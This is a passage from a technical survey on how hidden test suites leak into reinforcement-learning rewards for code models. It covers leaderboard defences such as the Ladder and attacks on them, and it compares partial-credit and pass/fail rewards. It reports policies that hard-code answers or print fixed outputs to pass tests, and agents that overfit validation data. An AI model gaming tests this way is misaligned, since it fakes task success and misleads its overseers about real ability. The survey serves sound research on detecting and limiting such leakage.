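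Noise at these levels would protect a small suite very little. A pass/fail reward that is wrong 10% of the time can still carry 0.53 bits, so 80 of them can carry 42 bits, and the average gap on 20 tests could be as large as 86 points. To guarantee an average gap of at most 10 points through random flips alone, a team would have to flip 45% of the rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's model, the fraction of the learning signal that remains is 1 minus the sum of two error rates (the share of wrong programs that pass and the share of correct programs that fail), so a tenth of the signal remains when both rates are 45%.

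Thresholdout is better suited to occasional decisions about a whole model than to individual rewards. A team that keeps 1,000 validation problems could report whether each new model's validation score agrees with its score on a comparable development set. It would release the validation score itself only when the two disagree. The policy would still learn from its ordinary rewards, and Thresholdout's noise would affect only the team's choice of model.

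## What have leaderboards and research agents shown in practice?

Researchers and contestants have used some test sets thousands of times, usually without the protections the theory recommends. Their results have mostly held up on new data, which the worst-case limits do not predict. Whether the results of a policy in training would hold up as well depends on what kept these people from overfitting.

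### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests in which people may submit as often as they like. The organiser chooses a step size η, and the leaderboard handles each submission as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the contestant's best published score by more than η, publish the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
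3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

If the step is 1 point and the published score is 70%, a submission that gets 70.8% right leaves the score unchanged, while one that gets 71.7% right raises it to 72%. A contestant who tries 500 small variations may see the same score every time.

This keeps the transcript short, because with a step of 5 points a score can rise only about 20 times before it reaches 100%. A list of which submissions raised the score, and the new score each time, records everything the contestant has learned. By Blum and Hardt's formula, the list takes about 358 bits for 1,000 submissions. Exact scores on 4,000 labels could carry nearly 12,000 bits over the same number of submissions.

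A smaller step η makes the published score more precise, but it also allows more improvements, which lengthens the transcript. For k submissions and n labels, rounding adds an error of about η, and by the counting theorem overfitting adds about √(log k / ηn). These two errors are equal when η is about (log k / n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt's bound on the total error has the same form, (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) up to a constant factor. On a leaderboard that publishes every score, the error can grow as √(k/n), so the Ladder can accept far more submissions for the same error. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if contestants fix all their submissions in advance.

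The bound is consistent with the proof that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions, because the Ladder has to be accurate only about the best submission so far and leaves most other questions unanswered.

Organisers rarely know the right step size before a contest begins, so Blum and Hardt also built a version that calculates it from the submissions. A new submission must beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the label-by-label difference between their errors. When the two submissions make nearly the same errors, s is small, so a small improvement is enough.

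A test of this version used the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, with the attack changed to keep only the random lists that raised the published score. After submitting k random lists, the attacker had a score no further from the truth than the score of the luckiest of k random lists would be. Each new record is harder to beat by luck, so the attacker finds only about log k useful lists instead of k/2.

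Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. In the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three moved on the public one, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the contestants had hardly overfitted Kaggle's own leaderboard, and they had been responding to its scores, not the Ladder's. The test therefore shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and the simulated attack.

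### Ways around the Ladder

Zheng found a weakness in the version that sets its own step. The attacker first submits a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single 1 with a single 0 in each new submission. Each swap changes only two labels, so the required improvement is about 1.4/n. A swap that corrects both labels gains 2/n, which is enough for the leaderboard to reveal it.

A fixed step prevents this, but Zheng estimates that keeping the leaderboard's error to 1 point then takes about a million labels. Contestants can also get around the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, because a new account has no previous best to beat.

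In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked the Ladder on the small datasets common in medical research. Their attacker predicts a number, such as a patient's test score, from many measurements. The attacker submits one model per measurement and keeps the measurement whose model last raised the published score. It then tries adding each of the others.

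In one simulation, none of the 1,000 measurements was related to the outcome, and the leaderboard used about 40 samples to score submissions. After ten rounds, or nearly 10,000 submissions, the average squared error on the leaderboard was about 0.4, although a useless model should score about 1. To make it harder to tell which measurement helped, Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose publishing an average score over random resamples of the hidden data.

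### Old benchmarks, new test sets

Most researchers use benchmarks without trying to attack them. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost a decade on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

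Chance could explain only about one point of the drop on ImageNet, where the new test set had 10,000 images. The rest probably came from overfitting to the old test images or from the new ones being harder. To distinguish these causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Overfitting should have made newer models' scores fall further, because they followed more years of tuning on the old images, but their scores fell less. On CIFAR-10, a method that predates modern image networks dropped from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

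Small differences in how people chose the images had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues asked paid workers whether each candidate photograph showed a particular object. Average ImageNet accuracy was 2 points higher than on the old test when they used the images workers selected most often, and 12 points lower when they matched the selection rates of the original images. All the images had correct labels. Differences in how hidden tests are chosen could similarly distort a comparison between a policy's scores on old and new tests.

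This evidence doesn't rule out all overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the comparison between old and new models would not have shown it.

Kaggle allows a cleaner comparison because its public and private leaderboards use labels from the same test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred contests and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise reports that public and private scores generally move together during a contest, though with considerable variation.

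Results on small test sets deserve more suspicion. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. That is about 100 scores per task, whereas the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt replayed had about one submission for every two labels. The ARC Prize organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

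### Why people overfit less than they could

Whitehill's attack on the cancer-screening contest proved that a contestant can overfit a Kaggle leaderboard, so where leaderboards are not overfitted, the reason must lie partly in how people normally work. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers follow the Ladder algorithm without knowing it. A researcher who checks only whether a new model is clearly better than the last one ignores the small score differences that an attacker would exploit.

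The models are also similar to each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows, in theory and in experiments, that similarity between image classifiers lets researchers reuse a test set more before they overfit to it. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 75% of 10,000 images. If their errors are independent, the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. If they agree on 85% of the images, the standard deviation is at most 0.39 points, because only the other 15% can affect the difference. Chance therefore has less influence on which classifier a researcher picks.

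Another possibility is that researchers explore only a small range of models. Recht and colleagues point out that people evaluate only models trained by standard methods that already do well on the training data, which are a tiny fraction of the models a network's weights could represent. Bertran and colleagues also discuss work by Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt on "natural analysts", who may, for example, give extra weight to recent results or stay close to their first idea. These habits limit how well an analyst can combine many old answers. The definition of a natural analyst covers some forms of gradient descent, so it may be relevant to policies as well as people.

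Finally, successful strategies may be easy to describe. Even after seeing thousands of scores, a researcher often ends up with a familiar type of network and a few well-chosen settings. Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang proposed measuring how many bits it would take to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If a few bits are enough, the model can't depend much on the particular test examples, however many scores the researcher saw.

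These explanations can all be true at once, and the ImageNet results give little evidence for favoring one over another. The explanation based on short descriptions is hard to test on people because nobody can make a researcher forget what they learned from earlier scores, whereas an AI agent can start again with no memory of them.

### Research agents with one bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus to develop models on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying and generating images, and modelling language. The main agent, called the explorer, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received feedback based on a hidden validation set. A separate holdout set of the same size never influenced the feedback.

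With numerical scores, the explorer made up to several hundred attempts per dataset, and its validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets. The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit indicating only whether the explorer's latest model had beaten its best one so far. On every dataset, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout data as those with full scores, or slightly better. Much of the useful information was evidently in large differences between approaches, which one bit was enough to detect.

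One-bit feedback also limits how far the final model's validation score is likely to be from its true accuracy. Suppose an explorer has 50 attempts and must stop after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so about 14 million transcripts can lead to the seventh improvement, equivalent to 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the final model's score is then within 4.7 points of its true accuracy at 95% confidence. A tighter calculation, which accounts for accuracies near 100% varying less by chance, gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets. The observed gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

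Next, the researchers tested whether the explorer's strategies had short descriptions. Whenever the explorer found a new best model, another agent read its records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received this prompt and the training data, but not the validation data or the explorer's code. The reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

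The prompts conveyed information, because reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first model. In one language-modelling run, the strategy involved about 30 unusual choices. It still worked when the agent compressed it to 16 tokens, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens, which left no room for the batch size and some other settings.

The formal guarantee for these prompts is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can hold more than 500 bits, which allows a gap of nearly 20 points on 5,000 examples. The prompts were shorthand for standard training choices, and there are far fewer prompts of that kind than strings of 32 arbitrary tokens. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to use this fact to tighten the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

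### When agents had the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then deliberately encouraged overfitting to check that their method could detect it. They gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to maximise validation performance above all else. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set, to as few as 200 examples for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that would reward memorisation.

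The explorers trained on the validation data, and 38 of 102 checkpoints overfitted, meaning that their validation result was more than 10% better than their holdout result. Reproducers working from 128-token prompts couldn't match these validation results. The researchers raised an alarm whenever the explorer's validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints (100% sensitivity) and raised 6 false alarms among the other 64 (91% specificity).

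This kind of overfitting was easy to catch because the reproducers had no validation data and were told to ignore any step that used it, so they couldn't copy the explorers' main trick. The explorers that received only scores didn't overfit noticeably, so the experiment couldn't test whether the check would catch a model that gradually fitted the validation set through its scores. A policy that learns hidden tests from rewards would be closer to that untested case.

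### Error budgets for self-improving agents

Some agents use a benchmark to decide which changes to make to themselves, such as to their prompts or tools. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a false promotion as a change that passes such a test but brings no real improvement. Its method, REUSE, limits the risk of even one false promotion during a whole run, even if every round uses the same evaluation set.

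In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes. REUSE compares each changed version with the current one, using only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. If the change made no difference, each version would be equally likely to win such a task. REUSE promotes a changed version only if it wins so many of these tasks that luck is a very unlikely explanation. The agent then learns which change REUSE promoted, if any, but sees no scores.

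Because the agent reacts to earlier decisions, REUSE has to allow for every series of decisions that could have occurred. If the agent proposes eight changes per round and has had three promotions before round 100, those promotions could have happened in about 80 million ways, each of which could have led to different proposals. REUSE divides the total permitted risk among all the comparisons that could arise. If the total is 5%, each comparison at this point is allowed a risk of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

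This tiny share is less restrictive than it looks, because the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows only with the square root of log(1/permitted risk). If two versions differ on 10% of 10,000 tasks, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for a single test at 5% risk.

Sun and colleagues tried the method on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types. A language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran each experiment 30 times. They used 50,000 separate examples to check whether promotions were real improvements. The table shows selected results with 2,000 evaluation examples. The promotions are totals over the 30 runs, and the last two columns are averages in percentage points.

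| Rule for accepting changes | False promotions | Final improvement | Overstatement on the reused set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scorer if it beats the current version | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Keep a population of the best versions | 89 of about 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Divide the risk equally among all planned comparisons | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

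REUSE reduced false promotions from up to 20.7% to zero, but its final classifier was no better than the one produced by accepting the highest scorer, so the false promotions did little lasting harm here. Dividing the risk equally also prevented them, even though that rule doesn't account for how the agent reacts to earlier decisions. Many of the false promotions may therefore have come from picking the luckiest of many candidates, which would happen even with fresh data in every round.

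The simplest rule also overstated the improvement by less than half a point, far below the worst case. Choosing one of eight candidates or none, 200 times, can reveal 634 bits. With 2,000 examples, the counting theorem would allow that much information to make the final score 33 points too high.

False promotions can be more common when the evaluation set is smaller. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) used 200 validation examples and 30 rounds on two question-answering benchmarks and the programming benchmark APPS. An agent that accepted every change that raised its score was wrong about 46% of the time on average. On APPS, where the score was the fraction of test cases passed, it was wrong 41% of the time with one language model and 50% with another.

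Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the expected proportion of harmful changes instead of trying to prevent every one, so it can accept more useful changes than stricter rules. It reduced the average proportion of accepted changes that brought no improvement to 2.8%. However, its guarantee assumes that reusing the validation data inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, which they cannot determine exactly from the data.

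Published claims about self-improving systems are often hard to check for this problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies and found that only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to choose changes to the system.

### What carries over to training

Like Thresholdout, these findings apply most directly to the tens or hundreds of choices a training team makes about whole models, such as the learning rate or which checkpoint to keep. The one-bit experiments suggest that the team could hide the exact validation scores from whoever makes these choices and lose little or no performance.

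Fifty one-bit answers about 5,000 validation examples amount to 0.01 bits per example, while the pass/fail rewards in the running example amount to as much as 4 bits per test, or 400 times more. For any one problem's tests, the number of bits per test matters more than the total number of rewards in the training run, which can be in the millions.

The explorer's models also learned their weights from the training data. Validation feedback could influence them only through the training program, which usually contained little more than a list of settings. In reinforcement learning, the rewards change the weights directly, and the change is not normally limited to anything as short as a 32-token prompt. The closest equivalent to such a limit is the 26-byte update that Morris and colleagues trained.

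A training team can't easily solve this by using the Ladder to compute rewards. Suppose each reward were the policy's best pass rate so far on a problem's 20 tests. Eighty such rewards could carry at most 69 bits, compared with 351 if each reward were the current program's pass rate. But the counting theorem still gives no useful limit for a suite this small. The reward would also stop changing once any program had passed every test, even if most later programs failed, so the policy would learn nothing more from the problem.

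Unlike the Ladder, GRPO amplifies small differences in score, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one program in a group of eight passes all 20 tests and the other seven pass 19, the advantages are the same as if those seven had failed every test. A careful researcher would probably ignore a difference of one test in 20, and the Ladder could be set to hide it.

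## How much more does a detailed reward reveal than pass/fail?

A training team decides how much of each test run goes into the reward, though it may have little control over how many tests a problem has. In the running example, one rollout produces 20 test results. The team can reduce them to a pass or fail, report how many tests the program passed, report each result separately, or show the policy a test that its program failed.

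### Four forms of feedback

As calculated earlier, an all-or-nothing reward reveals at most 1 bit, and a pass-rate reward over 20 tests reveals at most 4.4 bits. Reporting a separate result for each test allows 2^20 combinations, or up to 20 bits. If a failing case is shown as text, the limit depends on the length of the text. One whole number up to 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits, and a list of 100 such numbers takes about 2,000 bits.

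| Feedback on a program | Most bits per rollout | Most bits in 80 rollouts | Submissions a prober needs to find 20 random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 80 | about 338 or more |
| Pass rate | 4.4 | 351 | 77 or more |
| Separate result for each test | 20 | 1,600 | 20 |
| One failing case as text | 20 to 2,000 or more | the whole suite | 20 |

The last column assumes that each test input is a number up to 1,000,000. With separate results, the prober writes 20 programs, each correct only when a different binary digit of the input is 1. The 20 results for each test then give the binary digits of its input. With text, any program that is wrong on every input not yet seen reveals a new input and its expected output.

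With a pass-rate reward, the 80 rewards in the running example can carry slightly more than the 338 bits that specify the suite, so the bit count no longer rules out recovering the whole suite, as it did with pass/fail rewards.

*VERSE* puts the forms of feedback in the same order, for a system that tunes a coding agent on m validation tasks. Feedback on whether the latest version improved carries 1 bit per round, and a score carries at most log2(m + 1) bits, or 5.7 with 50 tasks. A list of changed tasks carries up to m × log2 3 bits, or 79 with 50 tasks, because each task can be fixed, broken or unchanged. (If the optimiser already knows which tasks passed, each task has only two possible outcomes, which gives the 50 bits mentioned earlier.) Complete records of the agent's attempts carry far more. Over six rounds, the paper's formula limits the average overstatement of the chosen version's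 score to 25 points with the single bit and 51 points with score feedback, but gives no limit with the list.

How close a reward comes to its ceiling depends on how good the programs are. The next table assumes that a program passes each of the 20 tests independently with the same probability.

| Chance of passing each test | Bits in an all-or-nothing reward | Bits in a pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
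| 50% | 0.00002 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.77 |

When programs fail about half the tests, an all-or-nothing reward is almost always 0 and reveals almost nothing. When they pass nearly every test, it reveals almost as much as the pass rate does. Real test results are correlated, which lowers the figures for the pass rate, but Li and colleagues still found plenty of detail. In groups whose rewards were not all equal, 47.2% of their programs passed some tests and failed others.

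Some rewards weight their checks unequally, which further raises the maximum information each reward can reveal. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes a reward for C++ programs that weights six checks by 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45, 0.025 and 0.025. These weights allow 33 different totals, or up to 5.0 bits, compared with 7 totals, or up to 2.8 bits, for six equal weights.

### Waiting times that add instead of multiplying

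Partial credit also changes how a policy can find special cases. Suppose a problem has five hidden tests, each with 10 possible outputs, and nobody can work out the correct ones from the problem statement. The policy guesses every output at random, a right guess on one test gives no clue about the others, and only a wrong guess can make the program fail a test.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, the policy has to guess all five outputs correctly in the same program, which takes 100,000 (10^5) rollouts on average. Under a pass-rate reward, it can keep four outputs unchanged and vary the fifth until the score rises, which takes 10 rollouts on average. Repeating this for each output takes an average of 50 rollouts in total.

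The figure of 50 assumes that the policy keeps a right guess after a single reward. Real learning takes longer, but partial credit lets it begin by rewarding each right guess. In 80 rollouts, a policy that had learned nothing would guess each output right about eight times. Its chance of guessing all five right in the same program at least once, which a pass/fail reward requires, is 0.08%.

More tests weaken the signal from each right guess. With five tests, programs that get a particular output right score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than programs that get it wrong. With 20 such tests, the difference shrinks to 0.75, because the other 19 guesses add more random variation.

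If all five outputs instead follow from a single convention with 10 possibilities, both rewards take 10 rollouts on average. Partial credit speeds up honest learning in the same way. A policy that has to handle five difficult edge cases can learn them one at a time, and these improvements earn the same reward as special cases.

### What partial credit buys

Li and colleagues compared the two rewards while keeping every other setting the same. In their main experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with each reward and tested it on new problems. The pass-rate policy learned faster at first, but the all-or-nothing policy caught up. After 768 steps, with one program per problem, the pass-rate policy solved 40.9% of the problems and the all-or-nothing policy solved 40.6%.

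With more attempts per problem, the pass-rate reward did worse than the all-or-nothing reward. The share of problems that at least one of 16 programs solved (pass@16) was 55.6% with the pass-rate reward and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues made four such comparisons, using three models and two training algorithms, and pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four.

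In the main experiment, one policy solved 2,702 of the 3,521 training tasks and the other solved 2,695, counting a task as solved if any sampled program passed. They differed on only 97 tasks. This is weak evidence against the detailed reward revealing much more about the tests than pass/fail does. If it had let the policy memorise many more tests over about 14 epochs, that policy should have solved noticeably more training tasks. But these counts would not show any test-fitting on tasks that both policies could solve anyway.

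The extra detail didn't help much because a high pass rate doesn't mean a program is nearly correct. In one task, programs had to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach and a small mistake failed them all. To see how common this was, Li and colleagues examined 392 tasks where no program in the group was fully correct, using a language model to classify the errors. In 57% of the tasks, at least one program with an unproductive approach received a positive advantage while one that needed only a small fix received a negative one.

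Mistral got a similar result in *Magistral* (2025), where Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with a pass/fail reward and for 250 steps with the pass rate. They discarded groups in which every answer received the same reward. With the pass rate, they discarded about a third as much data, but the final LiveCodeBench score was 2% lower.

In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) got better results from partial credit than from an all-or-nothing reward. They used almost-correct programs to find stronger tests that expose subtle errors, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 3,300 problems. A program that passed every test got a reward of 1.1, one that passed none got −0.1, and any other got a tenth of its pass rate. Partial credit raised the LiveCodeBench score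 from 65.41 to 66.30 with the original tests and from 67.84 to 68.39 with the stronger tests. The stronger tests helped more than the change of reward.

The gain from partial credit was largest, at 1.19 points, when Zhang and colleagues left out the step that filters invalid tests. A single wrong test makes every correct program fail under an all-or-nothing reward, but only slightly lowers their pass rates. Wu and colleagues put the error rate of their tests at 5.27%. If such errors were independent, about two-thirds of 20-test suites would contain at least one.

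Differences of one or two points can also come from chance. In *Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to write less common programming languages, three runs with the same settings scored from 19.87 to 23.00 on a version of LiveCodeBench.

Its experiment with partial credit had a clearer result. Programs that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer got a reward of 0.2. On held-out problems from the contest site Codeforces, 13% and 16% of programs were fully correct in two such runs, compared with 25% under the ordinary reward. The policies had often stopped trying to solve the problem and instead printed a fixed answer such as "0".

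That reward reveals very little about the tests, since almost any short program runs without errors. A reward can therefore reveal almost nothing about the tests and still teach the wrong behaviour. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) extends this kind of reward. A program scores 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 depends on its pass rate. The credit for syntax depends only on the program, so it can't reveal anything about the tests.

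### The most instructive pass rate

A policy learns most from pass/fail rewards when about half of its programs pass. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu and colleagues show that four measures of the learning signal peak at that pass rate: the reward's entropy, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures, the overall size of the advantages, and the number of pairs with one passing and one failing program. A group of eight programs has 16 such pairs when four pass, but only 7 when one or seven pass.

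Their method steers groups towards this point. If one or two rollouts out of eight pass, it starts new rollouts partway through a successful one. If six or seven pass, it starts them partway through a failed one. It then adjusts how much of the earlier rollout it reuses until about half of the new rollouts pass. On software-engineering tasks, training reached the baseline's best results 2.01 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter one.

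The entropy of the pass/fail result also limits how much it can reveal about the hidden tests, so steering the pass rate towards 50% raises both the entropy and that limit. How many of the additional bits are about the tests depends on whether programs fail because of ordinary bugs or because of conventions that the problem doesn't state.

A team can therefore reduce leakage and keep the 50% target by stating such conventions in the problem. More of the remaining failures then come from real mistakes.

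### When a policy reads the failing test

A model that sees a failing test as text can change its program immediately, without a weight update. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that revise a program over several turns. After each turn, the model sees one visible test that its program failed. To find out how far models trust this feedback, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests, so that no correct program could pass either.

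In one case, a model's first program passed all 16 hidden tests but failed two altered tests. The model then read one of the altered tests and revised its program, which now passed that test but only one of the 16 hidden tests. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after reading such feedback than on their first attempt.

Reinforcement learning on correct tests made this worse. Chen and colleagues counted the revisions in which a program changed to pass an altered test while still passing all the correct visible ones. For Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 229 before training to 855 after. In 435 of the 855, the program hard-coded the wrong answer. The number fell to 85 when the researchers included altered tests in the training examples but still based the reward on correct hidden tests.

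These cases show how strongly one readable test can influence a program, even when the test contradicts the problem statement. The altered tests were visible, so the cases are not examples of leakage through the reward. But if a team showed hidden tests this way, the policy could fit them in one attempt instead of relying on lucky guesses.

### Coarser rewards

A team can use several reward schemes to give partial credit without revealing the exact pass rate. The table gives each scheme's ceiling for 20 tests, averaged over the 80 rollouts of the running example.

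| Reward | Most bits per rollout | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with smaller partial credit | 4.4 | used in training |
| Pass rate rounded down to a multiple of 25% | 2.3 | proposal |
| Pass rate for three epochs, then all-or-nothing | 2.0 | similar schedule tried in training |
| 1 if at least 16 tests pass, otherwise 0 | 1 | proposal |
| Best pass rate so far | 0.9 | proposal |
| Pass rate plus heavy random noise | 0.5 | proposal |

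Giving less partial credit changes which programs training favours, but not how much the reward can reveal. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* multiplies an incomplete solution's pass rate by 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 0.1, but each possible pass rate still gives a different reward. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, one passes all 20 tests, three pass 15 and four pass 10. With an ordinary pass-rate reward, GRPO gives the three programs that pass 15 tests an advantage of +0.54. With Zhang and colleagues' reward, their advantage is −0.34, and only the correct program has a positive advantage. If no program in the group is correct, however, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller multiplier.

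When the pass rate is rounded, most special cases don't raise the reward until several are right at once. Suppose a program passes 10 tests and has to guess the outputs of the other 10, each with 10 possibilities. An exact pass rate rises whenever at least one guess is right, which happens in 65% of rollouts. The rounded reward rises only when at least five are right, which happens in about one in 600 rollouts. The drawback is that a policy that really fixes one edge case usually gets no credit for it.

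A threshold of 16 tests would give more groups both passes and failures early in training. But a program that fails four tests would get the full reward, so the reward would not train the policy to correct those errors, and policies often solve difficult edge cases last.

Suppose each program passes each test with probability one half, and the team adds normally distributed random noise with the same spread as the pass rates. Each reward can then carry at most half a bit about the test results, so 80 rollouts can reveal at most 40 bits. But the policy needs about twice as many rollouts to get an equally clear learning signal, which brings the limit back to 80 bits.

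A reward given only for improvement, like the Ladder-style one considered earlier, reveals nothing more about the tests once any program has passed all of them. Chen and colleagues trained with a bonus for improvement, but they added it to the exact pass rate, so the bonus didn't hide any information.

Li and colleagues tried the combined schedule, with a pass-rate reward for the first 256 of 768 steps and a pass/fail reward afterwards. The policy solved 40.6% of new problems when given one attempt at each and 57.8% when given 16, almost exactly the same as with pass/fail rewards throughout. In the running example, switching after three epochs would lower the ceiling from 351 bits to 161, still twice the ceiling for pass/fail rewards alone. Partial credit is therefore most useful when a policy solves too few problems to learn from pass/fail rewards, and a team can drop it once most groups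 contain a correct program.

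## How many times can a problem be reused?

A training team can also limit leakage by reusing each problem fewer times, because every reuse adds rewards computed from the same tests. But the team then needs more problems, and problems with reliable tests are expensive to make. Several experiments, nearly all in mathematics, have measured how much problems can be repeated before a policy's results on other problems get worse.

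### Experiments on repetition

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared different amounts of repetition. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Every run processed the same total number of problems, counting repeats. Some runs drew them from a large set, while others cycled through a small set up to 100 times. The researchers then tested each model on 500 unseen problems from the same collection.

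The error rate barely changed when problems were repeated up to 25 times. Beyond that it rose moderately, and at 100 repeats the models had clearly overfitted. Tan and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the number of updates, not the number of different problems.

In this design, runs with more repetition use fewer different problems, so their losses in accuracy could come from the narrower selection as well as from the repetition. A run with 100 repeats has a hundredth as many different problems as a run with none. The experiment could also have missed small losses below 25 repeats, because the main 7-billion-parameter base model's accuracy of about 34% has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 problems.

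In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked a single run in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH dataset for 20 epochs, with 8 rollouts per problem in each epoch. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking an answer.) For the first five epochs, the model's success on the training problems and on separate validation problems rose together. After that, it gained about 8 points on the training problems, from 68.69% to 77.06%, and almost nothing on the validation problems, where accuracy stayed at around 72%. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so their levels aren't directly comparable.

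The later epochs also made the policy's answers less varied. Between epoch 5 and epoch 20, average accuracy with one attempt on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems the policy solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues' five-epoch result doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that 25 repeats were harmless. Tan and colleagues tested whether a policy learns less from old problems than from new ones over the same number of updates, while Chen and colleagues tested when further training on the same problems stops helping. Chen and colleagues had no comparison run that switched to new problems after epoch 5, and such a run might have levelled off too.

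*RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in a run on 17,000 mathematics problems. The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, stalled or fell from around step 140. Versions of the policy saved later in the run kept learning to solve new validation problems, but failed on up to 35% of the validation problems that earlier versions could solve.

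Their remedy is to restart reinforcement learning periodically. They collect correct solutions from throughout a stretch of training, fine-tune the model that began the stretch on those solutions, and then begin reinforcement learning again. This raised average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 31.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 34.4%.

For code, a restart of this kind would not erase the information the rewards gave about the hidden tests. It discards the changed weights but keeps the programs that passed those tests, so a special case that helped a program pass would end up in the fine-tuning data.

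### Overfitting to problems and overfitting to tests

In these experiments, each test checks for a single correct answer. If a problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, every valid test for it requires 5,050. A policy that memorises 5,050 has overfitted to the problem, but the problem statement already implies that number, so this isn't leakage as defined here. Leakage would require a faulty answer key, such as one containing 5,005.

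A programming problem, by contrast, allows a huge number of valid test suites. A policy can overfit to the problem by memorising a correct program, which passes any valid suite but doesn't help with other problems. It can also overfit to the suite by writing a program like program C in the sorting example, whose special branch fits one particular list. Only overfitting to the suite produces a test-specific gap.

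A policy can keep a steady score on new problems even if it has learned the hidden tests for its training problems. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Yiping Wang and co-workers that found reinforcement learning effective with just one question and its answer. Knowing that answer can't help with other questions, so the improvement on them must come from something else, such as better habits of reasoning. The policy could improve in this way and still memorise the answer. For the same reason, scores on new problems can't show whether DRIVE's policy learned the hidden tests for the four programming problems it was trained on.

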